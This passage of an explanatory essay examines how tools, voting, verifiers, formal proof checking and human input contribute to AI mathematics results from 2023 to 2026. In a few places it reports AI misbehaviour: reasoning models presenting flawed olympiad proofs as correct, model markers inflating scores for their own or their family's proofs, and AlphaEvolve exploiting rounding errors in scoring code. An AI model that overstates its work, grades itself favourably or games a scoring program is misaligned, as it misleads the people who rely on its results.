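Python prints 190. If the model's code also subtracts the five small kiwis, Python prints 185, because it runs the code without checking whether the kiwis' size is relevant. On the school problems of GSM8K, this method with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, scored 15 percentage points higher than Google's much larger PaLM, which wrote out its reasoning in words. Because the models differed as well as the methods, we can't attribute the whole difference to Python.

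In 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT's paying users connect GPT-4 to outside tools, and Davis and Aaronson, both computer scientists, tested two of them that summer. One was Wolfram Alpha and the other was Code Interpreter, which runs Python. They wrote 105 original problems in science and mathematics:

| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical problems, often tedious | 8.25 | 10 |
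| 53 problems that need no calculation | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| 20 numerical problems of more natural interest | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Random guessing would have scored 22.6 on the 53 problems. Davis and Aaronson were confident that the tools helped, but they ran few tests of GPT-4 alone, so the table doesn't show by how much.

They singled out "interface" failures, in which GPT-4 couldn't put a problem to the tool in a useful form. It called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War, which it could already give without the tool, and then stopped trying. In another exchange it supplied the formula F = ma, requested F and got back "a m". But their marking suggests that the mathematics was a bigger obstacle than the interface. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 got no credit on 23 of the 32 tedious problems, and for 16 of those the recorded cause was a wrong analysis or a misunderstood question,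 which a better interface wouldn't have fixed.

Scores did improve with a better model. Davis repeated the test in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), after OpenAI had ended the plug-ins. Without them, the reasoning model o1-preview got 48 of the 53 calculation-free problems and 18 of the 20 natural ones right. The questions and answers had been online for about a year, so contamination may account for some of the improvement.

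OpenAI then combined the two developments in o3 and o4-mini. According to their system card (OpenAI, 2025), these models can use Python while reasoning. They can run a calculation and, if the result looks odd, try another before replying.

### The same model with and without tools

To measure what tools add, testers give one model the same questions with tools and without. The pairs below are in percent. The last column shows what share of the wrong answers the tools eliminated:

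```
share of errors removed = (with − without) / (100 − without)
```

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | AIME 2025 | 50.4 | 72.9 | 45% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | AIME 2025 | 92.5 | 97.9 | 72% |
| o3 | AIME 2025 | 88.9 | 98.4 | 86% |
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 93% |
| o4-mini | PyMath | 45.1 | 64.4 | 35% |
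| GPT-5 | PyMath | 67.5 | 71.9 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PyMath | 45.4 | 45.7 | under 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | Humanity's Last Exam | 14.9 | 19.0 | 5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8 | 64.7 | 18% |

The gpt-oss scores come from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The o3 and o4-mini scores without tools come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and those with tools come from a separate set of OpenAI charts, so the conditions may not match exactly. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka assembled PyMath, a set of competition problems, in *From Proof to Program* (2025). The scores for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, come from an online summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

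Tools help most on the AIME, partly because many of its problems become much easier with a computer. Epoch AI argues against reporting AIME scores with Python at all, since the organisers designed the problems to be solved by hand. OpenAI warns against comparing AIME scores achieved with tools to those achieved without them. The 2025 contest also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If gpt-oss-120b always solved the problem about triples with Python and never without it, that one problem would account for more than half of its gain at high effort.

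The gain from tools also depends on how much the model writes. With tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 22.5 points higher on the AIME at low effort, but only 5.4 points higher at high effort. Python probably replaces some of the working the model would otherwise write out. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) found that models gave shorter responses when they could use Python, because a few lines of code replaced long stretches of arithmetic. Its two models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, improved by an average of 14.0 and 14.8 points on competition mathematics. Those gains reflect both the tool and extra training in using it.

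Strong models also have less room to improve. GPT-5.2 scores 99.0% on Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, so a tool could add at most one percentage point. Measuring the share of errors removed accounts for this limit. By that measure, Python helped gpt-oss-120b more at high reasoning effort than at low.

On Humanity's Last Exam, models often fail because they lack knowledge that Python can't supply. Claude Mythos Preview could search the web as well as run Python, so its gain of 7.9 points with tools reflects both looking things up and calculating.

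A small net gain from using a tool can include many new successes and many new failures. GPT-5 solved 44 more of PyMath's 1,000 test problems with Python than without, which could mean 44 new successes and no new failures, or 100 new successes and 56 new failures. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that access to tools lowered the accuracy of frontier models by an average of 24% on AIME problems that were simple for them. Some of that drop may be a selection effect, because a model that did unusually well on certain problems will tend to do worse on them the next time, but a needless tool call also gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

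Many of the hardest tests don't have scores both with and without tools. In August 2025, OpenAI gave scores for FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, only with Python. Outside testers sometimes can't test a model without tools. For Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the testers had to use Google's app, where the model had code execution and web search built in.

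### A search in place of an argument

A program can find the right answer without showing why it's right. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39. A model that tests those forty values might conclude that the formula always gives primes, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PyMath to look for this kind of shortcut, choosing problems for which Python is helpful but not enough. Across the seven models they tested, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with Python. For problems that a model had solved both with and without Python, they asked GPT-5 to judge which solution had fewer reasoning mistakes. They conclude that models with Python tend to narrow their reasoning to what a program can check, which they call "tool-induced myopia".

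The average effect was small, with the judge preferring the solution written without Python in 52.4% of comparisons. It preferred the solutions written with Python for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the models whose accuracy rose most. Errors also shifted from arithmetic towards logic and unsupported assumptions, but some shift is inevitable once Python does the arithmetic. The clearest evidence is that people found the shortcut in about 55% of the solutions that the team's measures had flagged as high risk. The shortcut may not matter to a user who needs only a number, but a mathematician can't substitute a search that stopped finding exceptions for a proof.

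### Who wrote the code

An AI system's answer may depend on several kinds of code, and the kind matters when judging who solved the problem. If the model wrote the loops that count the triples, the program is the model's own work, just as a written solution would be. People wrote Python, Wolfram Alpha and proof assistants, but they wrote them for general use, without knowing the question.

Code that people write for the task at hand can contain part of the solution. If someone gives the model a function called `count_triples`, the model only has to call it. The result would still be reported as a score "with Python", even though a person did the mathematics. Only code written for the task counts as human input to the particular result.

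Some cases fall in between, such as Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, which relies on layouts that its designer wrote for each operation. The layouts supply the method for every sum in the test, though not the answers. In such cases, it helps to ask whether someone could have written the same code without knowing what the system would have to solve.

### Do tool gains vindicate hybrid AI?

Marcus thinks the gains from tools settle an old argument in his favour. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he argued that a language model with a Python interpreter is a neurosymbolic system, meaning one that combines a neural network with software that follows explicit rules. The researcher François Chollet uses the same definition. Marcus recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, mocked such hybrids in 2018 and credited recent progress to learning from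 data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus argued that companies had since added such programs and scores had risen. His main evidence was a chart showing that Grok 4 did much better on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. He thought the chart also showed diminishing returns from simply making networks bigger.

He's right that rule-following software makes these systems more accurate, and the AIME pairs are better evidence for it than his chart. Anyone who held that neural networks should do everything themselves was wrong on this point. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. That seems inconsistent with the existence of models that learn through training when to call Python.

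Later results weigh against the claim about diminishing returns. Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* gives 59.0% for a later Anthropic model, also without tools. Both scores are higher than the 44.4% that Grok 4's strongest version reached with tools. Marcus could reply that he meant scaling up training on raw text, and that reasoning models use symbolic techniques such as trying several solutions and combining the results. But if writing out several attempts counts as symbolic, almost any improvement would support his view.

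The strongest reply is that choosing and writing the right program is itself mathematical skill, and the network supplies it. Python can't solve a contest problem on its own, and it behaves the same whichever model calls it. On FrontierMath, the following models all had Python and no other tool:

| Model | FrontierMath, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.1% |
| o3 | 15.8% |
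| GPT-5 nano | 9.6% |

The tool was the same, so the differences come from the networks. The choice of program also matters. On one of Davis and Aaronson's probability problems, GPT-4 tried to estimate a tiny probability by simulating random trials. The event would almost never occur in those trials, so the method was wrong even if the code ran without errors.

Marcus partly concedes the point, but he writes that attaching an interpreter to a language model falls short of the integration he wants, and that the network's code can be "buggy, or altogether flawed" when a problem is unlike its training examples. He sees this as a reason to build more symbolic structure into AI, though his critics could take it as a reason to train networks to write better programs. The paired scores don't show which plan is better, because they compare the same network with and without Python, and neither setup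 is the more integrated system Marcus has in mind.

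## Programs that search, vote and check

Besides connecting a model to Python, a scaffold can run the model many times on the same problem. Extra attempts are easy to produce, but they are useful only if there is a way to identify the right one.

### Many attempts, one answer

A model that is right on 10% of its attempts (p = 0.1) has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 32 independent attempts. This follows from the formula used in the base-7 tests, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. But the user then has 32 answers, and about 29 of them are wrong.

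One way to choose is to take a vote. Consider a question with two possible answers, and a model that picks the right one 60% of the time. Five attempts include at least one right answer 99% of the time, which is almost meaningless, since five guesses will usually cover both options. A majority vote needs three or more of the five to be right:

```
10 × 0.6³ × 0.4²  +  5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4  +  0.6⁵  =  0.683
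```

If a model is right 60% of the time on a single attempt, a vote of five attempts is right only 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy, to 32% with five votes.

The alternative is a verifier, meaning a program, model or person that judges whether a proposed answer is correct. On hard problems, even a fairly good verifier can pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, then in 32 attempts an average of 3.2 right answers and 1.4 wrong ones will pass, so about 69% of the passed answers are right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, that figure falls to about 17%, because there are far more wrong answers for each right one, even though the verifier is just as accurate on each kind.

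Scaffolds need verifiers more for mathematical proofs than for most tasks. Two correct proofs of a theorem rarely match word for word, so a scaffold can't choose the most common answer as it can with a nine-digit product. Olympiads, the contests in which the world's best school students write proofs, became the main test.

### Confident and wrong

In the spring of 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Each model made four attempts at every problem, with no voting or selection. Two experienced olympiad competitors marked each proof out of 7, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems. DeepSeek-R1's May version averaged 12.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full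 marks.

The models made few mistakes in algebra. More often they skipped an essential step by calling it trivial, or checked a pattern on small cases and asserted that it always held. They also tended to try the same wrong strategy on every attempt. That undermines the formula above, because attempts that share a mistake aren't independent.

Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models nearly always presented their answers as correct. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous solution.

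Petrov and colleagues also had models mark proofs, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution for comparison. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges had given them 0.9. o4-mini's marks were much closer to the human judges' marks, but it gave 41.3% more points to proofs by OpenAI's models, its own family. A scaffold that relied on these markers would have accepted many bad proofs.

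### One model, several scores

MathArena, a testing project run by many of the same researchers, then tested models on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, in *MathArena*). This time the scaffold had each model write 32 proofs of a problem and choose one through a knockout tournament, judging two proofs at a time. Human experts marked only the winning proof. The researchers repeated this procedure four times for each problem.

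GPT-5 scored highest of the six models, averaging 16.0 points out of 42, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3. A bronze medal required 19 points. After looking through some of the unselected proofs, one judge estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament, compared with Gemini's 32% with it. This rough estimate suggests that the models were better at comparing proofs than at writing them. Selection can't help when none of the drafts contains a correct proof, though, and Gemini scored zero on Problems 2 and 6.

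Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had the same model repair its drafts. Their scaffold works like this:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above the final answer and tells the model to report partial results instead of guessing.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning per request and almost always used them up in step 1, so this step gives it room to continue.
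3. The same model gets a new prompt that casts it as an olympiad marker. It goes through the proof line by line and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but needs a better reason. The prompt forbids it to fix anything.
4. Optionally, the model checks this list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof, and the scaffold goes back to step 3.

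The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes five checks. If a flawed proof had an even chance of passing each one, it would pass all five about 3% of the time. That figure again assumes the checks are independent, but the same model writes and checks the proof. A misconception that leads the model to write a bad step may also lead it to approve that step, which is one reason Huang and Yang suggest combining different models in future.

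They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six IMO problems this way, and that Grok 4 and GPT-5 did the same. The improvement over MathArena's figure is striking, but the tests of Gemini differed in much more than the checking:

| Test of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempts | Who chose the proof | Hints | Who marked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, no selection | 4, averaged | No one | None | Independent experts | 10.3/42 |
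| IMO, best of 32 | 32 for each final proof | The model, by tournament | None | Independent experts | 13.3/42 |
| IMO, checking and revising | Number not given | The model, after five checks | On two problems at first, later none | Huang and Yang | 5 of 6 problems |

The hints were to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Huang and Yang later got solutions to both without hints, using more computation, and conclude that the hints only shortened the search. That is fair as a claim about what the system can do, but shortening the search is still a real contribution. If a model tries induction in one attempt out of ten, a person who suggests it saves about nine attempts out of ten.

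Huang and Yang say only that they ran the procedure "some number of times", and they judged the proofs themselves. In remarks quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, they said they had checked the solutions carefully and would soon release an automatic version, so a person may have carried out some of the early steps by hand. They published every proof, so anyone can check them. Their score of 85.7% is slightly puzzling, because five complete solutions are worth 35 points out of 42, or 83.3%.

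A later test resolves most of these doubts. MathArena ran the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after the code's release, and marked the results itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone, which would have placed it 92nd among the 434 human contestants, and 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have placed it 3rd. The scaffold clearly works beyond the contest its designers had in mind. But the comparison can't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of much more computing, because no one gave the model alone the same number of tokens.

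This system is almost entirely general-purpose. Its code works with any capable model, and its prompts contain nothing about particular problems, although they include instructions to be as rigorous as olympiad markers expect. After the hints were removed, people supplied only the problem.

All three models still failed Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. Gemini found an easy arrangement with 4,048 tiles and wrote a faulty proof that no arrangement could use fewer. The correct answer is 2,112.

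### Gold in 2025, full marks in 2026

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had stronger unreleased models. Both scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems, enough for a gold medal, and both failed Problem 6. Five human contestants had perfect scores. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI did not enter and instead tested its model separately, in two 4.5-hour sessions without the internet or other tools. Three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and called the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow" (Dawn, 2025).

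Google and OpenAI also prepared their systems differently. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that Google's system explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them before it answers. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on tackling IMO questions. OpenAI described its model as a general one, not specially adapted to the IMO. Neither company published enough for outsiders to tell how much of its system's performance came from the network and how much from the search around it.

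Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the result should not be very surprising, because earlier public models already had much of the raw ability. Huang and Yang's results support that view, since a better scaffold brought a public model to about the same score within months.

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the IMO in Shanghai. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports Xiaohongshu's statement that no language model had done this before under the IMO's official judging. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had a fixed time to submit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly banned human intervention and that the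 organisers marked its model's solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

According to the same report, Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 out of 42 for each. His test was informal and carries less weight than official marking. Still, olympiads no longer separate the best systems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena retired its competition tests in favour of questions from new research papers. The top score on these questions rose from a little under 20% for GPT-5 to 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol in about a year.

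In one of the new tests, models must try to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. The marker doesn't have to follow any difficult mathematics, because every claimed proof must be wrong. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved one, whereas models tested on the 2025 USAMO claimed success almost every time. Choosing among a model's attempts is much easier when it admits failure. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes claimed to have proved false statements.

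### Proofs that a program can check

In all these olympiad results, someone had to read the proof and decide whether to believe it. A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of that work. The proof has to be in a formal language, in which both the theorem and every step have an exact meaning. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```
theorem even_square (n k : Nat) (h : n = 2 * k) :
    n * n = 2 * (k * n) := by
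  rw [h, Nat.mul_assoc]
```

The first two lines state that if n is twice k, then n × n is twice k × n. The last line is the proof, in which Lean replaces n with 2 × k and regroups the multiplication to make the two sides identical. Lean turns this into a chain of elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed list of logical rules. If `k * n` were changed to `k * k`, the statement would be false for most numbers, and Lean would reject any proof of it, even one that sounded plausible.

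It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The model can be unreliable, and the scaffold can discard a million failed attempts, because the verifier will reject a wrong proof. In terms of the earlier calculation, the verifier's false-pass rate is practically zero, so even a very small success rate per attempt is useful.

The user still has to trust the kernel and, more importantly, the formal statement. Lean can't check whether that statement matches what the person meant. In its natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. A careless translation that uses subtraction can therefore produce a theorem that is true but doesn't mean what the person intended.

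AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used such checking to solve problems from the 2024 IMO. A language model proposes the next step of a proof, Lean applies the step and returns what remains to be proved, and the system searches through possible sequences of steps. Its designers based the training on AlphaZero, an earlier program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof trained on a huge number of problems that another model had translated into Lean, and it learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. During the contest it also trained on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

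AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system built for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

The system worked under different conditions from the students. As Luong and Lockhart acknowledge, experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean and later translated the proofs back, and the computing took two to three days. When a problem asked for all numbers with some property, the system had to propose the answer itself and then prove it. But the experts turned each English question into an exact statement, a step Lean can't check. They made these six translations specifically for the contest, whereas Lean, the search and the trained model were general tools for formal mathematics.

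The gold-level systems of 2025 read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language, but people had to mark the proofs again. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the IMO because it was working on reasoning in natural language. Huang and Yang defend the use of natural language because most mathematicians can't easily read formal proofs. For a user who can't judge the mathematics, however, a proof that a program has checked is worth more than one that merely reads well.

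### When people write the scoring program

For some problems, a short program can measure how good a solution is, so checking it requires neither a marker nor a formal proof. Google DeepMind built two well-known systems for such problems.

FunSearch appeared in *Nature* in December 2023. One of its problems concerns cap sets. Take all the points in eight dimensions whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, and choose as many as possible so that no three lie on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. The four-dimensional version is equivalent to dealing as many cards as possible in the game Set without any valid trio. FunSearch divided the work as follows:

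```
people wrote:      rank every point with priority(point)
                   take the points in that order
                   keep each one that completes no line
                   score = number of points kept

the model wrote:   priority(point)
```

FunSearch keeps the functions that score best, shows a few of them to a language model and asks for a better one. It runs each new function, records the score and repeats the cycle about a million times. Most of the suggestions are useless, but the scoring program discards them. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, while the largest previously known had 496.

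The language model and the cycle of proposing and scoring can be used on different problems, but people wrote the scoring program for each one. In this case they also wrote the greedy procedure around the priority function. They had already decided that a good cap set could come from ranking the points, which is a substantial mathematical choice. But no one told the model how to rank them, and the new result came from the ranking it found.

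AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, works on the same principle with stronger Gemini models and can rewrite whole programs rather than one short function. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. People still supplied a starting program, marked the parts that AlphaEvolve could change and wrote the code that scored the results.

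Such a score proves less than a Lean proof can. It's easy to confirm that the 512 points contain no line, but the score doesn't show that 513 are impossible. The search will also exploit any flaw in the scoring program. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it exploited loosely written scoring code, for instance by using rounding errors, so they had to write the code carefully. In systems like these, human experts define exactly what counts as a solution instead of finding it themselves.

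### A million moves without a mistake

Voting can also keep a long calculation correct if the scaffold holds a vote at every step. In Apple's study, reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and pegs, at around eight disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

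Their system, called MAKER, requests one move at a time from the model. Each request contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a method for choosing the next move. The model returns the move and the resulting position, and the scaffold puts that position into the next request. As in Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, the model receives only what it needs for the current step, so a long history can't interfere.

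For each move, the scaffold collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, the chance of settling on the right answer is:

```
P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
```

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution:

| Error rate per reply | One reply, no vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
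|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 0.1% | almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote divides the error rate per step by about 99 in the first row and 999 in the second. At an error rate of 0.1%, a task a thousand times as long would therefore need a lead only one vote larger. This is why voting on each step works so much better than voting on complete solutions. If a complete solution is almost certain to contain a mistake, there will be few or no correct ones to vote for.

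Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of three votes, so the system made more than three million requests. It solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

The formula assumes that a mistake in one reply doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next. This was nearly true. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The request listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and in some replies the model read one list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top one, and moved disk 13 there because 14 is larger. If the model had misread that list more often than not, more votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

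To make shared mistakes rarer, the scaffold discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one of the longest, the model made an early mistake and then kept returning to the question of whether it had misunderstood the stacks. An earlier version of the software tried to repair badly formatted replies, but this led to more cases where two replies to the same step were both wrong.

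The voting and the rule about long replies would work for many tasks, but the rest was built for this puzzle. Every request includes the solution method: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. People also decided that each step would be one move, and wrote code that rejects any position in which disks 1 to 20 don't each appear exactly once. A conventional program could follow the same method without errors or voting.

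Meyerson and colleagues accept this. They wanted to test execution and deliberately left out what they call insight, meaning working out what to do. Their result on execution is convincing. It shows that the collapse at eight disks wasn't a fixed limit on how many steps a language model can contribute to. It also supports Sinha and colleagues' argument that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible. But it doesn't show how many useful tasks can be divided into steps that a model nearly always gets right.

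A smaller experiment in the same paper begins to address that. People designed the cycle of splitting, solving and combining, but the model itself proposed how to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and how to combine their answers. Other copies of the model voted on the proposals, the partial answers and the combined result. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of those with six digits. A year later, the leading models in Mohsenvand's test multiplied 20-digit numbers correctly in a single reply, so better models now outperform this use of voting, at least on multiplication.

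## What people contributed to the research results of 2026

Readers can easily see what people contributed to FunSearch and MAKER, because those contributions are written as code. In research mathematics, a person may help by typing a remark into a chat or by deciding to drop one idea and try another. Reports often describe all of this only as "guided" or "assisted", which is too vague to show what the person did.

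### Seven kinds of help

It helps to separate seven kinds of human input:

- Choosing the problem means deciding what to work on, including which version of a question to attempt.
- Supplying a method means giving the system an idea for the proof.
- Steering means reacting to its work along the way, for example by dropping an approach or combining two partial results.
- Selecting means picking the attempts worth continuing and the results worth announcing.
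- Checking means finding out whether the proof is right.
- Formalising means translating the theorem and its proof into a language such as Lean.
- Explaining means writing the argument so that other mathematicians can follow it, see which ideas are new and find out where the rest came from.

These contributions differ greatly in value. Asking a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes no insight, because everyone in the field already knows the problem matters, but spotting a neglected question that turns out to be important and solvable can be a large part of an achievement. The value of suggesting a method, such as the hint to use induction in Huang and Yang's olympiad work, depends on how likely the system was to find it alone.

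Every proof also relies on earlier mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, noted that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he still thought that no human should get credit for the solution. His view fits the earlier rule for code, under which a published theorem would count as a general tool, like Python, and not as human input to the result.

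The names on a paper are a poor guide to who did what. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI now signs its mathematical results as a company, Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. David Holmes helped write the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement asking mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to keep authorship human. He told the magazine that authorship used to combine having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions, only some of which a language model can do.

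### Grading autonomy

In early 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grading scheme modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. They proposed it because only a few experts can judge how new or significant most results are, which had allowed misinformation about AI mathematics to spread in the press. The scheme's first scale describes who did the work: mainly people with some AI input, people and AI in collaboration, or an essentially autonomous AI. The second rates the mathematics, with negligible novelty as the lowest level.

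An AI can work alone on something that hardly matters, so keeping the scales separate prevents the common mistake of confusing autonomy with importance. DeepMind's agent Aletheia writes, checks and revises proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia tackled four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős autonomously, and a more general version of an Erdős problem with people. The DeepMind scheme gives three of the four autonomous results the lowest novelty rating and the fourth the second lowest.

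*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) grades how people and AI agents work together rather than the results they produce. At its highest level, "AI as Research Associate", a person brings an idea or a well-posed question and outlines a plan, and the agent carries it out. The person checks in occasionally, adjusts the priorities, verifies the results, confirms that they are original and decides what is worth publishing. Some results from the autumn of 2026 involved less human help than that, so the scale already needs a higher level.

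### Four results compared

DeepMind's scale is the easier one to apply to finished results. Four results from the last months of 2026 show how much the human contribution can vary.

In September OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Three days later the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new method for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the least total weight. On 2 December DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the DeepMind AI agents that did the work.

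| Kind of input | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Riemann hypothesis | Minimum spanning trees | Cohen–Lenstra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | OpenAI | Alpöge | Unclear | Unclear |
| Supplying a method | Disputed | Alpöge at first, then mainly Claude | AI | Unclear |
| Steering | Partly OpenAI's researchers | Alpöge | Very little | Pagano |
| Selecting | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
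| Checking | Lean | Lean, run by several groups | The authors | Computer check of the main theorems |
| Formalising | AI | Claude and Alpöge | Unclear | Unclear |
| Explaining | OpenAI's written proof | Hardly begun | The authors | Unclear |

On the DeepMind scale, the Riemann and Cohen–Lenstra proofs are collaborations. The spanning-tree result is close to autonomous, although people rewrote it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could fit either category, depending on who is right about the method.

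These announcements describe how people chose among attempts less than they describe any other human contribution. A person who reads twenty attempts and keeps the promising one has done real mathematical work, but the published proof doesn't show it.

### Navier–Stokes and a disputed method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f        with ∇·u = 0
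```

The terms on the right are the fluid's internal friction, its pressure and any outside force f. Without the friction term, these are the Euler equations. A blowup is a flow that starts out smooth and reaches infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof constructs one using a smooth outside force. A blowup without an outside force is a stronger result, because the fluid's own motion must produce it.

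*Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026), summarising OpenAI's account, reports that the successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once. They reached a proposed solution in 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. The search took about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent, not counting the groups that didn't succeed.

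Different groups worked on different versions of the problem, and a result about the Euler equations was fed back into the search. According to Shepherd's summary, OpenAI's coding tool Codex combined the groups' insights. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas between teams. Both accounts may be true, but credit depends on who chose which ideas to pass on. Codex deserves credit for that choice if it made it, but if people did, they were steering the search at the points where it mattered most.

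The more serious dispute is over the method. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on blowups with Alpöge, and they released their own results at almost the same time as OpenAI. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in a blog post (*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, 2026) that these results extend an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

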